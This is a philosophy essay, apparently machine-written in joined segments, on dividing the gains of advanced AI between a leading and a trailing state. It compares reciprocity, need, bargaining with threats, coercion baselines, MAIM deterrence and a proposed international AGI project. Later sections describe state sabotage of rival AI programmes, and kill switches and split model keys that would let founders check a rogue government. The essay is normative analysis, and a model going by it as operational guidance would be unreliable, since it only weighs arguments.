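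A theory based on need has the opposite problem, because it is hard to say where its demands stop. Lister points out that if justice required improving the position of the worst off, and disability counted in deciding who that was, a society might have to spend vast resources on ever smaller improvements for its most disabled member. He thinks such a strongly egalitarian principle makes sense only for the benefits of cooperation. If equality applied only to the 30 units that Leader and Trailer add by cooperating, and each kept what it would have had alone, Trailer would get 10 units plus 60 per cent of 30, or 28. The choice of baseline therefore matters to egalitarians too, unless they apply equality to everything the two states have.

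### People who never bargain

Governments do the bargaining in the running example, and a rule that rewards threats gives the 42.5 units to Trailer as a state. On a subject-centred view, the claims belong to Trailer's people. If their rulers kept most of the units for themselves, the people would still not have what justice requires.

People in states without leverage have the same claims as people in states with it. Suppose a third state has 25 people for every 100 in Leader and Trailer combined, and can neither add to the 100 units nor destroy any of them. Under either form of reciprocity, it gets none of the units. If everyone has an equal claim, each person gets 0.8 units, so the third state gets 20, Trailer 48 and Leader 32.

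Most of the people affected by a division meant to last have not been born, so they can't reward or punish anyone now alive. In *Varieties of Reciprocity* (2012), the philosopher David Schmidtz explains that standard reciprocity concerns what we owe to people who have already done something for us. It doesn't cover those who cannot do their share. He also describes other kinds, including transitive reciprocity, in which people pass a benefit on instead of returning it. A generation that inherited a great deal might owe something to its successors on that basis.

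A subject-centred theory covers future people more directly, because they will have needs whether or not they can do anything for us. But including them makes it harder to say what an equal share is, because each state's population will change, partly as a result of the division itself. If shares followed population, a government could raise its share by encouraging its people to have more children, which would make population size a new kind of bargaining asset. Fixing shares by today's populations would avoid this but would ignore most of the people concerned.

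Subject-centred theories also limit who has claims of justice, as the case of animals shows. Gauthier wrote that people benefit from their dealings with horses but don't cooperate with them, so morality as he described it doesn't cover horses. A theory that bases claims on needs could include them, but one that bases claims on the capacity for a sense of justice has less reason to. Lister accepts that we have no duties of justice towards creatures wholly incapable of such a sense, except perhaps those who once had it or will develop it. He considers the duty not to cause them pointless suffering a duty of humanity. Rawls was more cautious, treating the capacity as sufficient for claims of justice without insisting that it was necessary.

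### Two defences of reciprocity

In *Reciprocity* (2012), Schmidtz imagines a judge who gives a serious criminal only six months' probation because he owes the man a favour. Returning favours is usually good, but it's plainly the wrong principle for sentencing. Schmidtz holds that any single principle is only one element of justice, though he places reciprocity at the core of a just society.

He therefore partly agrees with Allen Buchanan's critique. In *The Limits of Reciprocity* (2012), he quotes the complaint that justice as reciprocity cannot recognise "morally arbitrary exclusion from the class of subjects of justice". He accepts that it would be odd for a theory to ignore the institutions in which people exchange favours, but he doesn't think every principle has to address them, because people get much of what they are due from one another. On this view, Trailer can have a claim of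 reciprocity based on what its cooperation adds, and its people can have separate claims based on need. This keeps reciprocity but rejects the thesis Buchanan attacked, that people acquire claims only by contributing.

Andrew Lister defends a more ambitious version. He starts from the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that a principled commitment to treating well those who treat you well lies between egoism and strict impartiality. Barry objected that this still means returning like for like, which excludes people with nothing to give, even if we measure benefits from a fair baseline. Lister answers by separating those who can't reciprocate from those who won't. He argues that the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. A severely disabled person who contributes nothing shows no disrespect to anyone and has the same claim to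 the benefits of cooperation as other people, but someone who could contribute and refuses does show disrespect, which can limit what others have to share. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* presents the same argument as a way to reconcile reciprocity with a subject-centred ethic.

Lister holds that some duties don't depend on reciprocity. One must not torture even a torturer, and one must save a drowning person who would not have done the same. He treats the duties to give aid and to repair damage in the same way. Between countries, he recognises an unconditional duty to help create just institutions if the burden is reasonable. Countries have a duty to share equally only once such institutions can assure each side that the other would share too. This depends on whether the poorer countries would share if the positions were reversed, so rich countries can't excuse themselves by pointing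 to other rich countries that give nothing.

For Leader and Trailer, this test makes intentions matter more than weapons. If Trailer would have kept everything for itself had it won the race, Leader has no duty to give it an equal share, however much damage Trailer could do. A threat of sabotage is some evidence that Trailer would have done so, but not proof, since it might be threatening only because Leader refuses to share. Leader can't keep what it has by blocking the institutions that would provide the assurance, because its duty to help build them doesn't depend on what Trailer does.

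### Why the powerful would comply

The most persistent objection to subject-centred theories is that they give the powerful no reason to do what justice requires. For example, equal shares would give Leader 40 units, although it could have 60 without any agreement. Gauthier argued that theories in which people choose principles under special conditions, such as a veil of ignorance, don't show why it is rational to follow those principles once the conditions no longer hold. He thought that theories that do claim to show this rely on a controversial idea of reason that already includes moral assumptions.

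The objection is correct if a reason must appeal to self-interest. Allen Buchanan and Rawls don't accept that condition. Most people recognise a reason not to rob a helpless stranger even when the robber would certainly get away with it, and they don't change their minds if the robber doesn't care. Gauthier's own theory also provides no reason in the cases where the weak most need one, because it gives Leader a reason for restraint only if Trailer has something to offer and Leader would gain more from cooperation than from coercion.

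Even people with a sense of justice may hesitate to comply alone. Lister notes that Rawls assumed people's willingness to do their part depends on believing that others will do theirs. Within a country, courts and tax authorities help create that confidence. Leader and Trailer have no shared authority over them, so each would have to judge from the other's conduct whether the other would share if it were ahead. Trailer may have a just claim to 60 units, but a standing threat to wreck Leader's programme would make it harder for Leader to believe that Trailer would honour the same claim if Leader were behind.

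## Threats as a limit on what can be enforced

Someone who agrees with Allen Buchanan that power gives nobody a claim still needs to know which divisions the powerful won't overturn. On the last of the five views, Trailer's ability to sabotage Leader's programme affects only which agreements will hold, not how just they are.

### The enforceable range

The enforceable range contains the divisions that give each side at least its disagreement payoff. If Trailer does nothing when talks fail, it needs at least 10 units and Leader needs at least 60, leaving at most 40 for Trailer. If sabotage follows failed talks, Leader needs only 20 and Trailer only 5, so Trailer can get up to 80.

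| If the talks fail | Leader's minimum | Trailer's minimum | Trailer's maximum | Midpoint of Trailer's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer does nothing | 60 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Trailer sabotages | 20 | 5 | 80 | 42.5 |

Sabotage lowers Trailer's minimum by 5 units. It also lowers Leader's minimum by 40, which raises Trailer's maximum by 40.

Suppose justice requires an equal share per person, which gives Trailer 60 units. Without sabotage, this division can't be enforced, because Leader would get 40 and could have 60 on its own. If the alternative is sabotage, Leader would accept 40, so the just division becomes enforceable. But so does a division that gives Trailer 80 units, including 20 that belong to Leader's people. Smaller shares for Trailer also become enforceable. If refusal led automatically to an attack, Trailer would be better off accepting 6 units than refusing them, although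 it could have had 10 by leaving Leader alone.

The range widens only if Leader believes that Trailer has bound itself to attack. Otherwise Trailer's share stays between 10 and 40.

### What the argument from stability supports

If the parties will overturn any division that ignores threats, that is a reason only to leave each side no worse off than it would be without a deal. The figures of 25 and 42.5 are midpoints of the two ranges, and choosing a midpoint requires the separate assumption that both sides should gain equally.

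Esteban and Sákovics would reply that the range shrinks as the talks go on. Once 60 units are set aside for Leader and 10 for Trailer, a fight over the remaining 30 would again bring Leader 60% and Trailer 10%, or 18 and 3 units, so any deal must give them at least 78 and 13. Trailer's range narrows from 10–40 to 13–22 and eventually to 14.3, or to 20 if the starting point is sabotage.

So even if stability picks out a single division, it differs from the one the threat point gives under equal division. The reasoning also requires that the amounts already set aside stay safe during any later fight. As evidence that partial agreements can survive a conflict, Esteban and Sákovics mention countries at war that agree not to bomb civilian targets. Such an agreement seems harder to arrange here, because an attack on Leader's data centres would damage everything Leader expects to have and could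 hardly be confined to the last 30 units.

If more than one division is stable, another criterion is needed to choose among them. One possibility is to choose the stable division closest to the just one. Suppose Trailer has 20 of every 100 people and its just share is 20 units. That share is within the stable range whether or not Trailer is capable of sabotage, so it gets 20 either way. If its just share is 60, it gets 40 without the means of sabotage and 60 with them. On this rule, the capacity for sabotage makes a difference only when Leader would otherwise hold out for more than its due, so a state that already gets its just share gains nothing by building a weapon.

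### Threats as constraints in bargaining theory

Economists have formalized a similar idea. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) describe earlier work by Bhaskar Dutta and Ray that applies a norm of equality as far as possible while giving every individual and group enough to stay in the agreement. In Ray and Vohra's own solution, a group's outside prospects can also rule out a division, but the parties apply Nash's rule to the remaining divisions without subtracting those prospects from the payoffs.

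The difference matters even for two parties, if we distinguish deadlock from leaving the negotiation. Ray and Vohra cite Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, who argued, with support from their experiments, that an outside option worth less than the deal on offer should have no effect. A bargainer can use the option as leverage only by threatening to take it, and the threat is credible only if taking it would leave the bargainer better off than accepting the deal.

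Suppose that Leader and Trailer can't touch any of the 100 units while they negotiate, so a deadlock gives both of them nothing. If neither could leave, they would split the units equally. But Leader can get 60 by leaving, so it has to receive 60, and Trailer gets 40. If they instead subtracted what each could have alone and split the rest equally, Trailer would get 25. Now suppose Leader expects sabotage if it leaves. It would then get only 20 by leaving, which is less than an equal split, so Trailer gets 50. Sabotage still helps Trailer, but by 10 units instead of the 17.5 it would gain under the subtraction method. Once Leader would get less than 50 by leaving, further destruction doesn't increase Trailer's share.

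With three or more parties, groups can also threaten to leave. In an example from Ray and Vohra, scaled here to 100 units, three parties can divide the whole if all of them agree, and one particular pair could produce 80 without the third. No other pair, and no party alone, can produce anything. If the pair left, its members would get 40 each. They would leave only if both gained, so the agreement holds as long as one of them already has 40. The solution gives 40 to one member of the pair and 30 to each of the other two parties. If the pair could instead claim its 80 units first and all three then split the rest equally, the outsider would get less than 7.

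This result depends on one condition that Ray and Vohra add to versions of Nash's conditions. If the rule chooses one of two agreements that no group would block, there must be some way to increase everyone's payoffs in both agreements, with the groups' threats unchanged, that doesn't change the choice. A rule that lets threats influence the division even when nobody would carry them out can fail this condition.

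The parallel with sabotage is limited, however. Ray and Vohra prove that groups' threats work as constraints, but their theory allows either treatment for a single party, depending on whether its outside option differs from what it gets in a deadlock. With only two parties, Leader and Trailer, there are no groups between the individual and the whole, so the theorem cannot be used to choose between 25 and 40. A "threat" in the paper is also something a group can obtain for itself, whatever happens to those left behind. Sabotage would bring Trailer less than doing nothing, so it would not be Trailer's best threat in this sense. The theory does show that one can fully account for power when asking which agreements will hold without also rewarding it when dividing the gains.

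### When Trailer has bound itself

Suppose Trailer has built a system that will attack unless Leader signs over 42.5 units, and Trailer can no longer switch it off. Leader can sign and keep 57.5 units, or refuse and be left with 20 after the attack. By binding itself, Trailer has made it impossible to enforce any division that gives it less than 42.5 units. Even a share of 25 would trigger the attack, although it is five times what Trailer would have afterward.

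Signing is prudent, at least if it doesn't invite more threats. It may even be a moral duty, because Leader's government is responsible to its own people, who would lose 37.5 units if it refused, and the attack would destroy 75 of the 100 units that people in both states and their descendants could have used. But Leader would owe that duty to the people who would suffer the loss. A shipping company may likewise owe it to a captured crew to pay for their release, without owing the pirates anything.

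What Leader owes Trailer depends on what Trailer was due before it built the system. If the system broke down the night before the signing, Leader should still hand over whatever it owes, and any remainder of the 42.5 units would have been ransom. If Trailer's just share is 60, Leader owes all 42.5 units and another 17.5. If it is 25, as on Gauthier's baseline, 17.5 of the units were ransom. If it is 20, 22.5 were. Handing over all 42.5 can be wise even if part of it is ransom. Trailer may have done wrong by threatening an attack, even if it gets only what it is owed.

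Trailer's threat doesn't make 42.5 a just share for Trailer. Someone might object that justice can't require the impossible, and that 42.5 is just because no smaller share will now hold, which makes it the fairest one Leader can give. But a division of 75 and 25 isn't impossible in the way that handing out 110 units would be. It is unavailable only because Trailer made it so, and Trailer can't cite its own arrangement to show that Leader has no complaint. The same applies to Leader. When it refuses to let Trailer have more than 40 units because it could keep 60 for itself, 40 may be the most Trailer can get, but Leader's refusal doesn't make that share fair.

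If this is right, an agreement made under threat can be worth signing and still leave someone with a legitimate grievance. Leader's people could reasonably ask for the ransom back if the threat ever disappeared. Likewise, if Trailer's people had settled for 40 units because Leader would accept nothing else, they could reasonably ask for the missing 20.

### Agreement, compromise and modus vivendi

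Philosophers who write about negotiation have long worried about agreements that end a conflict on disturbing terms. Luban's *Bargaining and Compromise* (1985) uses a familiar case in which Rich and Poor may share $1,000 if they can agree how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and will walk away if Poor declines. Poor needs the money and accepts. The negotiation has succeeded if the goal was an agreement, and perhaps also if the goal was to satisfy both equally, since $100 might please Poor as much as $900 pleases Rich. But it has failed if fairness requires equal amounts or a division according to need. Luban expects most people to find the result outrageous. He criticises social scientists who treat any agreement as a success, and argues that a negotiation may sometimes succeed precisely because it breaks down.

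One standard of fairness based on the bargaining itself calls a division fair if it matches what equally skilled negotiators would reach on average. Luban considers this standard for lawsuits settled out of court and doubts that it describes fairness at all. He finds it odd that, when the side with the weaker legal case has the stronger bargaining position, a settlement identical to a fair court's verdict would count as unfair. In the running example, the standard would count an equal share per person as unfair to Leader just because skilled negotiators would have settled on less for Trailer.

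Another defence of hard terms appeals to consent. Under what Luban calls the waiver theory, people who choose to negotiate give up the protection of a courtroom, like players who sit down at a poker table, so they can't complain about tough tactics. Luban answers that a trial can be so slow and expensive that the parties have little choice but to negotiate. He also describes a negotiation exercise that Steven Pepe gave to hundreds of lawyers, in which one side learns that the other's clients are illegal immigrants. Many of the lawyers used the threat of deportation to force a better settlement, which Luban thinks comes very close to extortion. Leader has even less choice than most litigants, because no court will hear the case if it refuses to bargain with Trailer.

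Some agreements between people who disagree about justice are different. Luban imagines a country where half the people think everyone should receive according to need and the other half think according to work. They settle on paying people for their work and topping up the incomes of those who would otherwise lack necessities. Nobody believes this mixed principle is the right one, and if either side is right, it is unjust. Yet everyone has good reason to accept it, because people who insist on their whole principle may get none of it. Luban calls this the paradox of compromise and says he has no solution.

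Leader and Trailer could reach a compromise of this kind. If Leader's people sincerely believe Trailer is due 25 units, and Trailer's people sincerely believe it is due 60, the two might settle on 40. Neither side would think 40 just, but each would have given something up to live on agreed terms with people whose moral views it took seriously. That is a better reason to concede than fear of attack. The outcome can look the same from outside whichever the reason, and a government is likely to act from both.

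Philosophers call an agreement a modus vivendi when the parties keep to it only because neither can do better. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls illustrated this with a treaty between two states whose interests conflict. Each complies because violating the treaty would not be to its advantage, but each is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. He thought such an arrangement was stable only while the balance of forces happened to support it.

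This is a serious weakness in a division meant to last a very long time. A share of 60 for Trailer holds only while breaking the agreement would leave Leader with 40 units or less. If Leader later hardened its data centres so that an attack would still leave it with 50, it could insist on keeping 50, and Trailer's people would lose 10 units they had a just claim to. Trailer would have to keep improving its weapons just to keep its share.

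Rawls did not think people had to remain in this position. His example was religious toleration in Europe, which Catholics and Protestants first accepted as the only alternative to endless war and later generations came to endorse on principle. A division that each side has moral grounds to accept has some chance of being endorsed in the same way. Leader's grandchildren might come to see an equal share per person as right, whatever first led their government to agree to it, but it is harder to imagine them coming to see a ransom as right.

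### What international law concedes to power

Under international law, a state cannot gain a valid claim by threatening force. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) of the Charter, which Global Governance Forum's *Beyond Dog-Eat-Dog* quotes, requires states to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against one another's territory or independence. If Trailer's attack would break that rule, a treaty that gave Trailer 42.5 units to prevent the attack would be void, though lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. The conference that drafted the Convention declined to extend Article 52 to economic pressure, which it condemned only in a separate declaration. A state may therefore gain a binding treaty by refusing to sell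 chips, but not by threatening to bomb the places where its rival uses them.

States often ignore the ban on force. The Global Governance Forum complains that some countries charged with keeping the peace have repeatedly violated the ban when it suited their interests. Their conduct shows how weakly the law constrains great powers, but whether breaking it entitles them to anything is a separate question.

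The UN Charter concedes a great deal to powerful states. It lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto any non-procedural decision, and the Council's decisions bind every other UN member. Yet in 1943 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had called for an organisation based on the "sovereign equality of all peace-loving states".

The drafters of the UN Charter appear to have granted the veto to secure the great powers' participation. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, the US Congress, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations a generation earlier, made clear that it required a veto. Stalin demanded one for the great powers at Yalta. Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that some form of veto was close to inevitable, though they stress that they spent about 20 hours on the note and that no expert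 has reviewed it.

On their account, Congress could stay out without threatening to attack anyone. The veto is therefore mainly a concession to the leverage of withholding cooperation, although the great powers' cooperation was worth having in large part because of their armies. One can think the drafters were right to grant the veto, because the alternative was an organisation without the states that could keep or break the peace, and still deny that citizens of five countries deserve more protection than everyone else.

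The need for consent may have required a veto for the two strongest states, but it didn't require every privilege that the permanent members ended up with. Van der Merwe and Hadshar find that France's permanent seat was far from inevitable. Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and France had to be talked into accepting. The Charter also didn't settle how often members would use the veto. Within a few years, the United States and the Soviet Union were using it on matters well beyond war and peace, which made the organisation largely ineffective during the Cold War.

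### Fairness and consent in a proposal for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for sharing control of advanced AI, combines principle and necessity in the same way. It proposes that a coalition of mostly democratic states build AGI together and ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network, and presents it as work in progress.

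The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the supply of advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half in proportion to population. Later members and investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Governments would vote according to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

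A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why votes should be weighted and fixed in advance. The table lists the two notes' main reasons for their terms.

| Term | Practical reason | Reason of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 52 per cent for the United States | It reflects American dominance and makes the plan feasible | None given |
| A small group of founders | They already share intelligence or control parts of the chip supply | None; Forethought calls the choice unjust to most of the world |
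| Equity and other benefits for countries outside the project | They discourage theft of AI models, racing and brinkmanship | Sharing benefits is "also fairer" |
| Weighted votes | The United States would find them easier to accept | One vote per country would give people in small countries far more influence than others |
| Fixed votes | Otherwise a country could seize power by increasing its population | None given |

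The case for the largest shares rests almost entirely on consent. Forethought puts political feasibility first in its list of what an international AGI project needs. It acknowledges that the choice of founders is unrepresentative and says it isn't happy about this, but that there may be no other feasible way to prevent one country from making all the decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the underlying idea as giving other countries real influence over only a small number of decisions, so that the United States will agree to the rest.

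With at least 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could veto these decisions, because the other voters could not reach two-thirds without it. The other founders could block a major decision only by acting together or with later members.

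In the plan, the threat of sabotage is one reason the United States might agree to share at all. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone, from withholding chip-making equipment to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war. In terms of the running example, such threats lower Leader's minimum and make more generous divisions possible. Forethought adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the plan requires so little of the United States. Its companion note cites possible theft or strikes as a reason to offer outsiders benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Under the draft treaty, countries that attack members lose their good standing and, with it, their share of the profits.

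This is a reasonable way to argue for an agreement, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a just distribution. The need for consent supports giving the United States at least as much as it could expect by going alone, but it doesn't support 52 per cent in particular without an estimate of that amount. The plan would save the United States money, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips, and each of these benefits is a reason to think it could accept less. Countries with most of the world's people would have a similar complaint about their part of the 10 per cent. A wish to keep them from causing trouble can explain why they get that share, but it can't show that the share is enough.

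Forethought also argues on the merits for leaving most countries out of the project's government. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people greatly increases the diversity of moral views in charge, while extending representation to all eight billion adds much less. Most of the people the project will affect haven't been born and would have no vote in either case. This argument may show that a coalition is a tolerable way to make decisions, but it doesn't justify giving the coalition's own citizens most of the proceeds.

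Forethought intends the terms to be temporary. The members would replace them within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A time limit suits an agreement that people accept only because they can't yet get a fairer one. But the balance of power may have changed by then. If the project had given the country that controlled it a decisive advantage, that country could do very well without a new agreement, and everyone else would have a narrower range of possible divisions than before.

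To guard against this, the plan would give every founding member a limited power to sabotage the project. Each member's leaders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted AI models, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the whole. An American government that tried to take over the project could then lose much of what it hoped to gain. Other countries would have no kill switches. The draft treaty would commit to giving those in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" in the long term, but it doesn't specify how large that share would be.

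## When sabotage is a threat and when it is self-defence

A state may attack a rival's AI programme to extort a concession or to protect itself from the programme. All but the first of the five views need a way to tell these cases apart. Gauthier's proviso lets a party harm others when it must do so to avoid a loss of its own. The ROSE value doesn't handle conditional threats well, and calling a payment ransom assumes that the payer had a right to keep the money. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem through small cases of robbery and rescue.

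### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) set the terms of the modern debate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, one party coerces another when it credibly announces that it will attach a bad consequence to some action, and the other avoids the action at least partly for that reason. But ordinary offers also attach consequences to choices. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can both make someone choose between their money and their life.

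To tell the two apart, we compare the consequences of the recipient's refusal with a baseline. If you keep your money, the robber will hurt you, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their money. If you don't buy the drug, you will stay ill, as you would have anyway. Much as in Gauthier's theory, the baseline determines which losses a party can complain about.

Suppose Trailer demands 42.5 units and says it will otherwise sabotage Leader's programme. Leader will have 20 units if it refuses. The demand is a threat if Leader's baseline is 60, but an offer if the baseline is 20 or less.

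Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a task. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that this is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. Morality presumably requires the dealer to supply no drugs, but Nozick suggested that the demand is a threat because the addict expected to get the dose for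 the usual price.

Nozick's rule does little to settle disputes over shares. If Leader expects 60 units but has a right to only 40, it will prefer the baseline of 60, and any proposal that leaves it with less will count as a threat under the rule. That may explain why Leader feels coerced, but Leader still has no right to the other 20 units, just as the addict has no right to the drug.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gave rights a larger role. On his account, a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because it would violate their rights. It is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* add that Wertheimer thought different baselines were useful for different purposes, but that deciding whether coercion is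 wrongful seems to require a moral one. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, illustrates the difference with a rescuer who demands $10,000 to save someone from drowning. The demand is an offer when compared with drowning, but it is also a threat if the rescuer has a duty to help.

According to *Coercion* (2026), another handout from the same course, Harry Frankfurt proposed a third comparison, with what would have happened if the person making the proposal had never intervened. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but no worse off than if he had stayed out of their lives, so he is only making a poorer offer. This resembles Gauthier's absence test.

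### One attack, three baselines

The same attack, which leaves Leader with 20 units, can be a threat or not on each of these baselines, depending on the facts.

| Baseline | Leader can complain of a threat if | Leader cannot complain of a threat if |
|---|---|---|
| What Leader expected | Its programme had been running undisturbed | Trailer had disrupted it for years, so Leader expected only 20 units |
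| What Leader would have in Trailer's absence | It built the programme by itself | It built the programme from stolen designs and would have had only 20 units without Trailer |
| What Leader has a right to | It has a right to all 60 units | It could get more than 20 units only by exposing others to a danger it has no right to impose |

The baselines can also conflict in a single case. Suppose Trailer has disrupted the programme for years, Leader built it without help, and Leader can get more than 20 units only by endangering other countries. Trailer then proposes to stop the attacks for a payment. The proposal is an offer compared with what Leader expected, a threat compared with what Leader would have without Trailer, and not a threat compared with what Leader has a right to.

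A party's expectations are the least suitable basis for dividing the future, because if Trailer made its attacks routine, a proposal to stop them would count as an offer. The absence test avoids this problem, but it misses some ways Leader can pressure Trailer. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island whose only prospective employer offers very low pay and stops anyone from building a boat. The job is better than destitution, but Zimmerman thought the offer was coercive because the worker would do better without the employer's interference. If Leader's export controls keep Trailer at 10 units when it could otherwise have had 30, Leader's offer of 25 is coercive in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in such cases the interference is coercive, not the offer. On either view, Leader can't use the weakness it caused as the starting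 point for a fair division.

A baseline of rights gives the most relevant answer, but using it requires already knowing what each side has a right to. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted the baseline to help explain where rights come from. It is less awkward for Allen Buchanan, who didn't base people's claims on bargaining.

Even a Trailer with a just claim to 60 units may be making a threat. If each person has an equal claim, Leader's people have a right to 40 units, and sabotage would leave them with only 20. Transferring 20 of Leader's 60 units to Trailer would leave Leader with the 40 it is due. Sabotage is a poor way to enforce a claim because it destroys resources without recovering any for the people with a claim to them.

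### What the deterrence proposals ask for

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a bid would endanger everyone if the state lost control of a system far more capable than humans, and would put its rivals' survival at its mercy if it kept control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the rivals' means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks.

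None of this is a claim on the leading state's wealth. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use their leverage to demand inspection, and they say they are not advocating attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, and asks what might turn this stand-off into an agreement with verification. A Trailer that wanted only this protection would accept 25 units with inspectors in Leader's data centres, and might refuse 42.5 units without them.

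The proposals are less clear about what the trailing state may protect. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, restates the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an "insurmountable geopolitical advantage". It also says that states would threaten projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. Both claims are plausible predictions about how states behave, but they are very different as justifications, because a state can lose a geopolitical contest without losing anything it had a right to.

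The think tank IAPS runs into a similar difficulty in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which asks whether China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. The paper counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls from power or the country stops being a great power. China's leaders may fear both outcomes enough to attack, but no country has a right to be a great power, and a ruling party's interest in staying in office is different from its people's interest in not being conquered. IAPS adds that disempowerment depends on the size of the gap between the two countries' AI systems, and that China would probably avoid it if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones.

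The Center for AI Safety promotes the strategy as a way to "ensure U.S. leadership", but the strategy also threatens sabotage against the "aggressive pursuit of AI dominance". A defender therefore has to explain when leadership becomes dominance. Calling the pursuit aggressive assumes that the leader has already passed that point.

### Whether being ahead is a threat

The case against Leader is that its race for decisive superiority puts Trailer in danger before Trailer has threatened anyone. If Leader succeeds, Trailer will keep its territory, its government and its 10 units only for as long as Leader chooses, even if Leader never demands anything.

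Leader's race isn't coercion on Nozick's definition, because Leader has made no proposal. But people may defend themselves against someone who is about to injure them, even if the attacker wants nothing from them. So the race could justify resistance without being coercive, provided it endangers something Trailer has a right to keep.

The natural reply is that being ahead is not aggression. Leader may want its AI systems for medicine and industry, and a country doesn't wrong its neighbours by becoming richer or more inventive. If the mere power to harm were a wrongful threat, Trailer's sabotage capacity would already wrong Leader, and every nuclear-armed state would wrong all the others. Joan McGregor's account of coercion, which focuses on bargaining power instead of baselines, requires that the weaker party depend on the stronger, that the stronger be able to influence whether the weaker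 suffers a serious evil, and that the stronger take advantage of this. A Leader that is merely far ahead might meet the first two conditions but not the third.

This is a good reply when a lead is temporary or leaves other countries able to defend themselves. It is weaker when the lead would be permanent, because Trailer could no longer respond if Leader's intentions changed. Leader's present good intentions then matter much less than whether it has made itself unable, or at least much less likely, to abuse its position.

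*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses measures the United States could take to reassure its adversaries if it built AI systems that would by default let it "easily trample" them. It suggests that making them more confident of their safety might be enough to prevent a war, but doesn't claim that this is the best option. Still, if Leader could reassure Trailer without giving up much and refuses, Trailer has more reason to fear it and a better case for resisting. If Leader does provide a reliable assurance, Trailer loses much of that case.

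Self-defence can also justify little in a division of resources, because reassurance can protect Trailer instead. A guarantee that Leader will never seize Trailer's 10 units protects Trailer from subjection without giving it any more resources. The two sides then return to the walk-away division, in which Trailer gets 25 units. Trailer could justly ask for more on grounds that don't depend on the danger from Leader, such as its people's needs.

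Self-defence can change the shares more if Leader's gains depend on endangering others. Suppose that, acting alone, Leader could get 30 of its 60 units only by rushing out a system it has no right to run, and that the two states could still produce 100 units together by building the system safely. Leader's legitimate baseline is then 30, and equal division gives Trailer 40. This is close to the 42.5 units Trailer could get through sabotage, but the extra 15 units don't depend on its power to attack, and neither does the compensation that Gauthier's proviso may require.

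### A test of motive

One way to separate extortion from self-defence is to ask whether Trailer would attack even if Leader had nothing to give it. An extortionist attacks, or prepares to, in order to get concessions, while someone who is only defending themselves has a reason to act whether or not they would get any.

The table applies the test to three versions of the example. In the first, Leader's new system has a 60 per cent chance of destroying everything both states have, so doing nothing leaves Trailer with only 4 units on average. In the second, Leader will use its superiority to take everything Trailer has.

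| Trailer's aim | Trailer's payoff if it does nothing | Trailer's payoff if it sabotages | Would it attack with nothing on offer? | What would remove its reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stop a dangerous system | 4 | 5 | Yes | Leader stops the system or makes it safe |
| To avoid subjection | 0 | 5 | Yes | A reliable guarantee |
| To extract territory or resources | 10 | 5 | No | Payment |

The test gives the expected answers here, but it can go wrong. If Trailer could claim some of the resources that Leader would lose, so that sabotage brought it 15 units, it would attack even with nothing on offer. The attack would pass the test despite being plain predation. The ROSE value has a similar difficulty with sabotage that itself benefits the saboteur. It therefore also matters whether the attack would protect something that already belonged to Trailer or gain it something that did not.

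A state acting defensively can also fail the test. Trailer might threaten to wreck Leader's data centres if Leader invades. Once the invasion had succeeded, Trailer would have no reason to carry out the threat for its own sake, just as a country that had already suffered a nuclear attack might gain nothing from retaliating. The threat is still defensive, because Trailer demands only that Leader not invade.

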